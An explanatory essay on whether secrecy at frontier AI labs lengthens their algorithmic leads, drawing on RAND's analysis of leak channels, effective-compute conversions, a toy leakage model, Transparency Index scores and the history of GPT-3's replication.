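# Whether Secrecy at Frontier AI Labs Lengthens Algorithmic Leads

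## How an algorithmic lead is gained, measured and lost

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability available. Through the 2010s the leading AI companies routinely published much of their research. Since about 2020 they have withheld more and more of it, including model designs, data and training details. Part of the reason is commercial, as the companies assume that rivals will take longer to match a model if they cannot read how it was built. Whether they are right matters to the companies, to governments that want to keep a national lead, and to anyone who hopes that a developer with a lead would use some of that time to work on safety.

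An algorithmic lead is how long one developer has a working technique before its rivals do. A capability gap is the time between one developer reaching some level of measured performance and another reaching it, whatever the cause. A lab with far more chips can be months ahead in capability without knowing anything its rivals don't, while a lab with a better method but few chips can trail on every benchmark. Secrecy affects the algorithmic lead, but outsiders can usually measure only the capability gap.

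### What counts as an algorithmic insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system. Some insights concern training itself, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and rules for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Others apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable. RAND's examples include distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of the parameters for each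 piece of text) and chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer).

The definition excludes chips, raw data, model weights (the learned parameters of a trained model) and what everyone in the field already knows. The distinction between weights and insights is useful because a thief can run a stolen model almost immediately, but needs chips, data and good engineers to use a stolen training recipe. The recipe can then be used on every later generation of models. The distinction is imperfect, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

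According to RAND, four properties determine how easily an insight gets out: its size, access (how many staff need it to do their jobs), the medium that holds it, and observability (how far outsiders can infer it from a system's behaviour). A person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. Code, slides and a researcher's memory are open to different kinds of loss. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, whereas anyone who uses a model that reasons at length before answering can see that it does so.

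RAND treats transferability and shelf life as affecting an insight's value to an outsider, but not how readily it leaks. Transferability is how well a technique carries over to other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays an advantage, until something better replaces it or somebody else finds it. RAND estimates this at anywhere from weeks to years.

Insights that take more information to convey are easier to guard, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between an insight's size and its value. Participants in their workshop of 20 experts remarked that the core of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

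### The parts of a lead

An algorithmic lead is roughly the sum of two periods. The pre-release period runs from the day a technique works inside a company to the first public sign of it, and the catch-up time runs from that sign to a rival's comparable result. The sum does not apply if a rival finds the technique before any public sign appears.

Outsiders know little about pre-release periods. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) repeats OpenAI's report that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who works outside the companies, notes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that a project called Q* existed at OpenAI by November 2023, ten months before the company released the reasoning model o1. The first public sign of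 a model can also come well before its release, or without one. Anthropic held back its Mythos model but published evaluation results a month after it began using the model internally.

Shlegeris guesses that access to one company's private information is currently about as useful to him as seeing all semi-public information 2.5 months early. The company staff he asked gave a similar median estimate. But he is judging usefulness for safety work, for which he ranks algorithms as the least important kind of inside knowledge, so his estimate is a poor guide to how useful the same access would be to a competitor. He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink while competition forces quick releases, and then to grow if one company gets far enough ahead to keep its models unreleased. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*,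 half also expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment.

Catch-up time has three stages. A rival has to notice that the technique exists and matters, reconstruct it from whatever information is available, and then train a model with it. Noticing can take a day if the technique is visible in a product, and knowing that something is possible can also persuade rivals to work on it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, compares this effect to the four-minute mile. Failed experiments add up during reconstruction. Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run for illustration, and notes that even a lab that instantly knew how to copy a rival's method would have to wait for the run to finish while the rival moved on.

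Secrecy can lengthen the time rivals take to notice and reconstruct a method, but not the time they need for the training run. Bostrom made a related point in 2017, that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator has an effective monopoly for a while even after giving it away. If rivals would match a published method in five months and a concealed one in eight, secrecy adds three months to the lead, not the full eight. The run also does not always take three months. Techniques applied after the main training run need no full retraining, so reconstruction, which secrecy can lengthen, may take up nearly all of the catch-up time.

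### How a secret ends

Sometimes the developer publishes its methods. Strong researchers like to work where they can build a public reputation, so a lab that forbids publication may find it harder to recruit them.

Staff also leave and take what they know with them. Bostrom listed the movement of employees and interns as an important channel for ideas even when the big labs were fairly open, and Epoch AI adds gossip between researchers at different companies.

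RAND counts 44 ways an outsider could obtain an insight without authorisation, through theft or accident, and grades defences against them in five security levels. RAND's experts worried most about leaks through people, including bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk at conferences. They judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems.

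Outsiders can also study a released model's answers, speed and benchmark results to infer parts of its design. A rival can train on those answers too, and this distillation may close a capability gap without the rival learning the technique. Trade secret law offers limited protection against inference from a product. To count as a trade secret, information must not be generally known, must have economic value because it is not known, and must be under reasonable protection. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that readily ascertainable information cannot qualify.

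The remaining way is independent rediscovery, in which a second group finds the technique on its own. How likely this is depends partly on how many groups have the resources to search for it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power behind each from the original papers. About half needed at most eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which a university group can obtain. The original transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight older chips.

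Barnett's estimates suggest that rediscovering an innovation takes little compute, and it probably does take less than the companies would like. But Barnett counted only experiments reported in papers, so the failed attempts are missing, and among innovations with non-negligible computing needs, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. The catalogue also contains only published innovations. Techniques that closed labs have not published may be harder to find, which could be why they are still secret.

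### Turning efficiency into months

To say how much a technique is worth in time, one needs the idea of effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A technique that lets a lab reach the same capability with half the computation has doubled the lab's effective compute. If effective compute in the field grows by a factor r each year, a technique that multiplies it by g is worth

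12 × ln(g) / ln(r) months.

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold gain each year. At 3× a year, if a technique doubles efficiency, a lab without it and with fixed computing power would need ln 2 / ln 3 of a year, or 7.6 months, of ordinary algorithmic progress to make up for not having it.

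Training compute for frontier language models is also growing, by 5× a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Multiplying the two rates gives 15× a year, so the same doubling is now equivalent to ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or 3.1 months. This second figure is the one to compare with a capability gap, because it measures how far behind the frontier a rival would be if the missing technique were its only handicap. By the same conversion, an otherwise equal rival with a tenth as many chips would be about 10 months behind. A technique that adds 10% to effective compute gives a lead of less than two weeks, but ten such techniques, if their gains multiply, give more than four months.

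The threefold rate is less certain than its frequent use suggests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about the same figure from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, counting the training done after the main run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the least training compute any model has used to reach a given score halves every two months.

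| Algorithmic progress per year | Estimate | Worth of a doubling, algorithms alone | Worth of a doubling, with compute growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | low end, Epoch AI | 12.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 7.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 10× | best guess, Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 2.0 months | 1.5 months |

The last two columns are calculated from the rates. The estimates of algorithmic progress differ thirtyfold, but when growth in computing power is included, the doubling time ranges only from six weeks to less than four months.

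A more awkward problem with the conversion is that the statistical method behind some of these estimates assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given moment. Epoch AI's post, written by a contributor to several of the estimates, concedes that this is clearly false. An algorithmic lead is a difference in software between labs, so the assumption rules out any such lead. The rates describe the field on average and cannot show which lab was ahead.

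A technique's value also depends on how much compute a lab has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments that trained older and newer designs at different scales. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at thirty times as many. The same leaked idea can therefore be worth many months to a lab with a large cluster and rather little to a lab with a small one. The move from the LSTM to the transformer also accounted for 72% of the gains measured in the experiments (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute). A secret of that size would be worth years, but most secrets are presumably much smaller.

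### A toy model of leakage

The conversion gives the size of an advantage but not how long it lasts, which the small model below illustrates. The model's numbers are unmeasured assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose that, if nothing else happened first, a secret would end through job moves after 18 months on average, through rediscovery after 12, and through study of the product after 9. Suppose also that the three act independently and that each has the same chance of striking in any month. The rates then add, and the average life of the secret is

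1 / (1/18 + 1/12 + 1/9) = 4 months.

This is much shorter than any of the three times taken alone. If the company tightens its contracts and internal access rules enough to halve leakage through job moves, the average time to a leak through that channel rises from 18 months to 36, and the secret lasts 4.5 months. If the company stops that channel altogether, the secret lasts 5.1 months. Keeping the product off the market, so that nobody can study it, makes the secret last 7.2 months, even with job moves at their original rate.

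This can be combined with the conversion above. Suppose a lab makes one private discovery a year that doubles its effective compute, and rivals need a three-month training run after each secret ends. Rivals then lack the technique for 7 months in every 12, so the lab's average advantage from it is 7/12 of 3.1 months, or about 1.8 months. Halving the leakage through job moves adds roughly four days to that average.

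Different assumptions would give a bigger effect. If departing staff were the fastest channel instead of the slowest, closing it would matter a lot, and much of the disagreement about secrecy is over which channel is fastest. The model also wrongly treats the channels as independent. They speed each other up, because a product launch prompts other labs to look for the method and a new hire with half an idea speeds up rediscovery. The assumption of constant rates is wrong too. Nobody can study a product before it exists, so a secret should be safer before release than after.

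### Two claims, and the trouble with before and after

The claim that secrecy widens leads comes from an argument about openness. In 2017, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* what would happen if developers shared their code and ideas freely. He reasoned that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front and the race would be tighter. This worried him because a leader in a tight race cannot pause for, say, six months to finish safety work without losing its place. The same reasoning implies that closed development widens the gaps between developers. Bostrom thought that breakthroughs under closed development might be large and confined to one small group, which could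 then get a long way ahead on a single idea. His argument was theoretical, and he offered no measurements.

The opposing claim is that ideas spread despite secrecy, because people change jobs, products give hints, and several groups work on the same problems at once. Shlegeris doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. But Shlegeris adds in a footnote that many open models probably trained on the outputs of closed ones. This weakens his inference, since the open models may be further behind in method than in scores.

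Both claims can be partly true. Ideas may always spread, but more slowly when a company hides them, in which case the dispute is about how many months secrecy adds to a lead. Epoch AI also observes that spillovers run in both directions, and that the large labs read their smaller rivals' papers. A company that reads its rivals' papers but publishes nothing may gain from secrecy even if each of its own secrets is short-lived.

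Comparing how long rivals took to catch up before and after 2020 would be a misleading test of secrecy's effect, because much else changed in the same years. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that observers noted companies became secretive just as their models became commercially valuable. The prospect of profit that encouraged secrecy also drew in capital and competitors.

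Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate how far compute outweighs differences between companies. They fitted the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to training compute, release period and developer. After allowing for compute, differences between companies accounted for 14–18% of the variation in performance. At the frontier they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last. The company effect is an imperfect measure of secret technique, because it includes good datasets and good engineering and misses any advantage that a company held for only part of the period. All the models were released after the turn to secrecy, so the study cannot show what publishing would have changed.

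Confounders can bias a before-and-after comparison in either direction. A leader whose spending outgrows its rivals' will pull ahead in capability even without secrets, and the comparison would credit secrecy with the gain. An increase in the number of rivals has the opposite effect. If leakage through job moves is halved in the toy model as before, but twice as many groups search for the same technique, rediscovery takes 6 months instead of 12. The average secret then lasts 3.3 months, down from 4, so secrecy would appear to have failed even though it made secrets last longer than they otherwise would have.

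A safer comparison uses published and withheld techniques from the same few years, when the rivals and their budgets were similar, and dates each step separately. Even then the sample is incomplete, because a secret enters the record only when somebody publishes, leaks or reconstructs it. The techniques that companies have kept entirely to themselves are missing, and those would be the longest leads.

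## What AI companies stopped publishing after 2020

The papers that companies publish with their models show roughly when the companies became more secretive. In 2020, OpenAI published most of the details of how it built the language model GPT-3, but not the weights. Its paper gave the network's design, its 175 billion parameters, the mixture of training text and the computation used in training, about 3.14 × 10^23 operations. Google released the weights, code and training text of T5, a smaller model from the same period.

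Google still published this much detail in April 2022, when its PaLM paper gave the model's design, its 540 billion parameters and the proportions of each kind of training text. A month earlier, its sister company DeepMind had published an influential rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Disclosure fell sharply in 2023, when OpenAI withheld nearly all such details for GPT-4 in March and Google withheld the size and design of PaLM 2 in May. A comparison of these two companies before and after secrecy should probably use early 2023 as the dividing line.

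The table compares flagship models from 2020, 2023 and 2025. "Outline" means a few general sentences. A company that names only the type of network gets a "no" in the first column. The 2025 entries on design, data and compute follow the scoring in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The other entries come from the companies' own papers, model cards and products.

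| Year | Model | Architecture and parameter count | Training data | Training compute | Training method | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | yes | sources and proportions | yes | yes | – |
| 2020 | T5 (Google) | yes | released | partly | yes | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | no | outline | no | outline | – |
| 2023 | PaLM 2 (Google) | no | outline | no | outline | – |
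| 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | no | outline | no | outline | – |
| 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | yes | size only | chip-hours | yes | – |
| 2023 | Qwen (Alibaba) | yes | size only | no | yes | – |
| 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | no | outline | no | outline | summary |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 (Google) | no | outline | no | outline | summary |
| 2025 | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | no | outline | no | outline | mostly summary |
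| 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | yes | size only | chip-hours | outline | none written |
| 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | yes | size only | chips and duration | yes | full |
| 2025 | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | yes | size only | no | yes | full |

Anthropic was founded in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023, so neither has a 2020 model. Meta and Alibaba had no comparable flagship that year. By the end of 2023, the three closed labs had little left to withhold except reasoning text, which models did not yet write as a separate step.

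Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see its architecture and count its parameters, so releasing weights almost automatically gives Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba a "yes" in the first column. Weights don't reveal how the model was trained, so DeepSeek's and Alibaba's accounts of their training methods are better evidence that they are willing to publish. Almost all companies now keep their training data secret, even those that release their weights. Meta listed the datasets behind its first Llama model, with proportions, in February 2023, but five months later it gave only the total amount of text for Llama 2.

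### What the Transparency Index measures

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators for its flagship model, such as whether it discloses the size of the model's training data. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle disagreements by discussion, and the company can then contest the result.

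The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Neither the rise nor the fall is a clean measure of what companies disclosed. In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies on public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit their own reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average company revealed new information about 16.6 of the indicators, so much of the 21-point rise came from asking companies for information.

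For 2025 the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55 new ones. Several of the revised indicators became stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers wrote reports on six other companies from public sources, and these scored about half as much on average as the reports that companies wrote themselves.

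The French company Mistral had the largest fall, from 55 to 18, but part of it is an artefact, because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025. Meta had the second largest, from 60 to 31, although it wrote its own report in both years. The harder questions don't seem to fully explain the falls, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 on the same questions. But seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, and nobody can say how many they would have lost on the old indicators. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

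The total score is also a poor measure of technical secrecy. Thirty-six of the 2025 indicators concern what happens after release, such as usage policies, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. At most another 36 concern how the company built the model, counting everything on data, compute, training methods and basic model properties. Some of these, such as water consumption and data workers' pay, would not help a rival learn the company's methods.

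The next table shows the totals and the 2025 scores on three technical topics, as a share of available points. "Data properties" covers the size and composition of the training data and whether outsiders can examine or replicate it. "Model information" covers the model's size and architecture, the models it derives from and the cost of running it.

| Company | 2023 total | 2024 total | 2025 total | Data properties | Compute | Model information |
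|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 20% | 11% | 75% |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic has the highest total of the seven companies but no points for data properties or compute. Alibaba has the second-lowest total but three of the four points for model information. An engineer trying to copy a method would learn far more from Alibaba's documents than from Anthropic's, so the totals rank these two companies in the wrong order for a study of algorithmic leads.

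The 13-company average also understates secrecy at the frontier. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, far less than the leading labs spend on theirs. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about the models that probably used the most compute.

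Yes-or-no scoring can exaggerate secrecy too. Meta received no point for Llama 4's training compute, but it stated that training took 7.38 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the chip's peak of about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Real runs perhaps reach a third to a half of the peak, so a rival can still make a useful estimate.

Cases in which a company stopped answering a question are better evidence than the averages. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and its training compute in 2024, but neither in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta stopped describing the stages of training and their objectives. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta also issued no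 technical report for Llama 4. These omissions differ greatly in how much they hinder competitors. OpenAI's cloud provider is publicly known and of no use to them, whereas the stages of training are part of how a model is made.

### Research papers

Companies also publish research separately from their model releases, and a paper can reveal a technique years before or after a product uses it. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI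 Research* (2025) reports that one current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

The scientists said DeepMind also held back papers that showed Google's models in a poor light or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Delaying such papers protects a company's reputation but has little effect on its algorithmic lead. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the process tells researchers early which work they can publish, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

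A six-month embargo can delay rivals nearly as much as permanent secrecy. In the earlier illustration, rivals match a published method in five months and a concealed one in eight, counting from the first public sign. If the paper appears six months after that sign, rivals who have been working on the method all along are three-quarters finished, and the paper lets them do the last quarter at the faster rate, in 1.25 months. They finish after 7.25 months, so the embargo adds 2.25 of the 3 months that complete secrecy would have added. This assumes that a product or rumour has already alerted the rivals. If the paper itself is the first public sign, the embargo lengthens the pre-release period by the full six months, unless somebody else finds the method first.

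Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, long had a reputation for openness, but in 2025 Meta began to require extra review before FAIR could publish, according to Huang and Weinberg in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* reports that LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down that September, partly over the appointment of another chief scientist. Meta reportedly added the review because other companies could benefit from FAIR's papers. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. Meta could have required extra review without banning papers outright, and neither account gives the number of papers it delayed.

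Counts of conference papers give a broader but less precise picture. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of empirical papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a 14% decline in the percentage of industry-funded papers since 2020. Both studies measure shares, which can fall even if companies publish as much as before, because universities may submit more papers. They also give every paper equal weight, so they would not show a change if a lab published as many papers as ever but withheld its most important results. An embargo on "strategic" papers would have roughly that effect.

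### The reasons companies give

OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying he expected it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Anthropic's stated reason is more plainly commercial. Wan and colleagues recorded that the company gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators in 2025, saying that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property.

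Google declined to disclose information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons for some of them. On training data it cited the risk that attackers would plant harmful material. On compute and architecture it argued that competitors could combine several harmless-looking numbers to work out its approach. The second argument is sound as arithmetic. For an ordinary transformer, training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in training. Anyone who knows two of these quantities can calculate the third. With GPT-3's published figures,

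3.14 × 10^23 / (6 × 1.75 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^11 tokens,

which matches the 300 billion tokens in OpenAI's paper. A rival that obtained the same figures for a current model would learn how the developer had divided its compute between size and data, which is an algorithmic insight by RAND's definition. How many months this would save the rival is another matter, since a lab with enough chips can run its own experiments on the division.

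Safety is a weaker explanation for most of what companies withhold. It might justify silence about a training method that makes models much more capable, but it is hard to see how it justifies withholding a model's total cost or the languages in its training text. Google cited confidential business information as its reason for withholding costs. Wan and colleagues suggest a legal motive for secrecy about data. Copyright holders are suing several developers, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. Secrecy motivated by fear of lawsuits may not lengthen a company's algorithmic lead. Training data is among the most secret items in both tables, so some of the visible increase in secrecy has little to do with protecting methods.

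### The labs that still publish

Several developers outside the closed American labs publish both detailed technical reports and open weights. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives the model's size (671 billion parameters in a mixture of experts), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time for the final training run (2.788 million chip-hours). It also describes how DeepSeek reduced the memory needed to generate text and trained much of the model in 8-bit arithmetic. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot described how it trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, using a modified optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training). The American non-profit Ai2 goes furthest, releasing the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the final weights.

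These reports limit what secrecy can achieve, because a closed lab can hide its own version of a technique but can't stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from finding a similar one and publishing it for the lab's other rivals to read. Barnett's catalogue of innovations drew on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described them in enough detail to study. No outsider could compile the same list for GPT-4 or Claude.

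Even developers that release their models openly hold back a good deal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Ai2 and a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code are exceptions, but their models are well behind the frontier.

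Some open developers have also moved towards closed release. Mistral's flagship in the 2025 index was a closed model, though its 2024 entry had open weights. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only as a paid service, but kept giving away smaller models. The Information's reporting on FAIR also described a wish at Meta to end the free availability of Llama, according to heise online. But in September 2026 Mozilla noted that a major American lab had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks.

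## GPT-3: a published recipe that took two years to copy openly

GPT-3 shows how long rivals take to match a model when its developer has published the method. OpenAI released *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) on 28 May 2020. The paper lists the settings for eight sizes of the model, including the number and width of the layers, the batch size and the learning rate. It describes the method as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2, with a bigger network, more varied text and longer training.

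OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the finished dataset. A rival could assemble a similar but not identical dataset from the sources named in the paper. OpenAI also didn't explain the software that split the training across many chips. Outsiders could use the model only through an online service.

Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up with GPT-3 in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts he wrote in late 2022 as a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning that they use all their parameters for every piece of text, learn by predicting what comes next, and took at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. The other two were weaker, and he included them because they looked like failed attempts at a GPT-3-like model.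 He counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it came within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. The project took about 500 hours, and he consulted roughly 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

### Who caught up, and when

DeepMind caught up first. It finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Gopher beat the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those DeepMind tried. DeepMind published nothing about the model for a year, so an outsider in late 2021 would still have thought OpenAI was well ahead. The table shows how long a model can exist before it becomes public. It counts months from the GPT-3 paper and uses Cottier's dates, several of which are estimates.

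| Model | Developer | Finished training | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7 | 18 |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | unknown | 12 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about 12 | 14 |
| PaLM | Google | about 18 | 22 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | about 19 | 23 |

Cottier was only 50% confident that HyperClova was as capable as GPT-3. Gopher and PaLM were clearly better than GPT-3, but neither developer released the weights. By Cottier's definition, OPT-175B was the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta gave its weights to researchers who applied for them.

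The 23 months are a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy, because most of them passed before Meta began the work. Meta went from the start of the project to a trained model in 78 days and published about four months later, so it must have started around 16 months after OpenAI's paper came out.

The copy was also much cheaper than the original. The ranges in the next table are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals. For team size, they generally extend 50% above and below his estimate.

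| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Compute cost including trial runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people (roughly 12–38) | 11 people (roughly 5–17) |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Newer chips explain most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. Meta's Nvidia A100s had 2.5 times the peak speed of OpenAI's V100s at a similar rental price. Meta also reported using 47% of that peak, against 21% for OpenAI. Together these differences account for a factor of about 5.6 (2.5 × 47/21), although the two companies may have measured utilisation differently. A follower who waits gets this kind of discount without learning anything from the leader.

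### Chips first, then people

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle for groups trying to build a GPT-3-like model. He estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (interval 3–81). GPT-3's raw training text would have cost about $660,000 to collect, and compute cost 31 times as much (interval 7–97).

The second obstacle was skilled staff. Salaries understate it, because a lab with enough money to pay a team may still be unable to hire one. One participant in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared training at this scale to a particle accelerator experiment, which needs many people with different backgrounds. Money can partly replace skill, since a richer team can afford more failed runs. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven labs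 had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million, but that four people with a combined two years of relevant experience might manage it with about $10 million.

EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, is the most useful test of this ranking because it had the recipe and was founded to replicate GPT-3. It took its training settings from OpenAI's paper because it couldn't afford to search for its own, and a cloud company lent it chips for free. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and performed clearly worse than GPT-3. Sid Black, the main contributor, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was too confident but put the chance above 20%.

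Knowledge of methods mattered much less to the followers. Cottier estimated that publishing all the training settings saves 8% of the total compute cost of a replication (1–20%). He also estimated that the lack of published training code from OpenAI delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six) and Meta by two weeks (one to six). Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a tool for training large models across many chips, and Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI all built on it. If these estimates are roughly right, withholding the code added little to Meta's 23 months.

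Algorithmic insight still had value, because the GPT-3 recipe was a long way from the best one. Cottier calculated that under DeepMind's March 2022 rule for dividing compute, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens would have matched GPT-3's predicted performance with 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third of what OpenAI used. At the growth rates used earlier, a threefold saving is equivalent to 12 × ln 3 / ln 15, or about five months. Meta had finished training OPT-175B before the rule appeared.

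### The conviction that scale would pay

Google and DeepMind had the chips, engineers and data before May 2020. Cottier thinks they did not appreciate how useful a GPT-3-like model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Many people shared their doubts. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, describes the general surprise, including the essayist's own, that so large a model had not run into diminishing returns.

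OpenAI had already given public reasons for confidence in January 2020, when it published scaling laws showing that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase. But a company may need to see a working model before it spends millions of dollars training its own.

The GPT-3 paper attracted little notice at first. OpenAI published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its big results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July, then peaked in the week of 19 July, after early users of the online service had posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Cottier ranks this publicity as the factor that most sped up the developers who followed OpenAI, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools.

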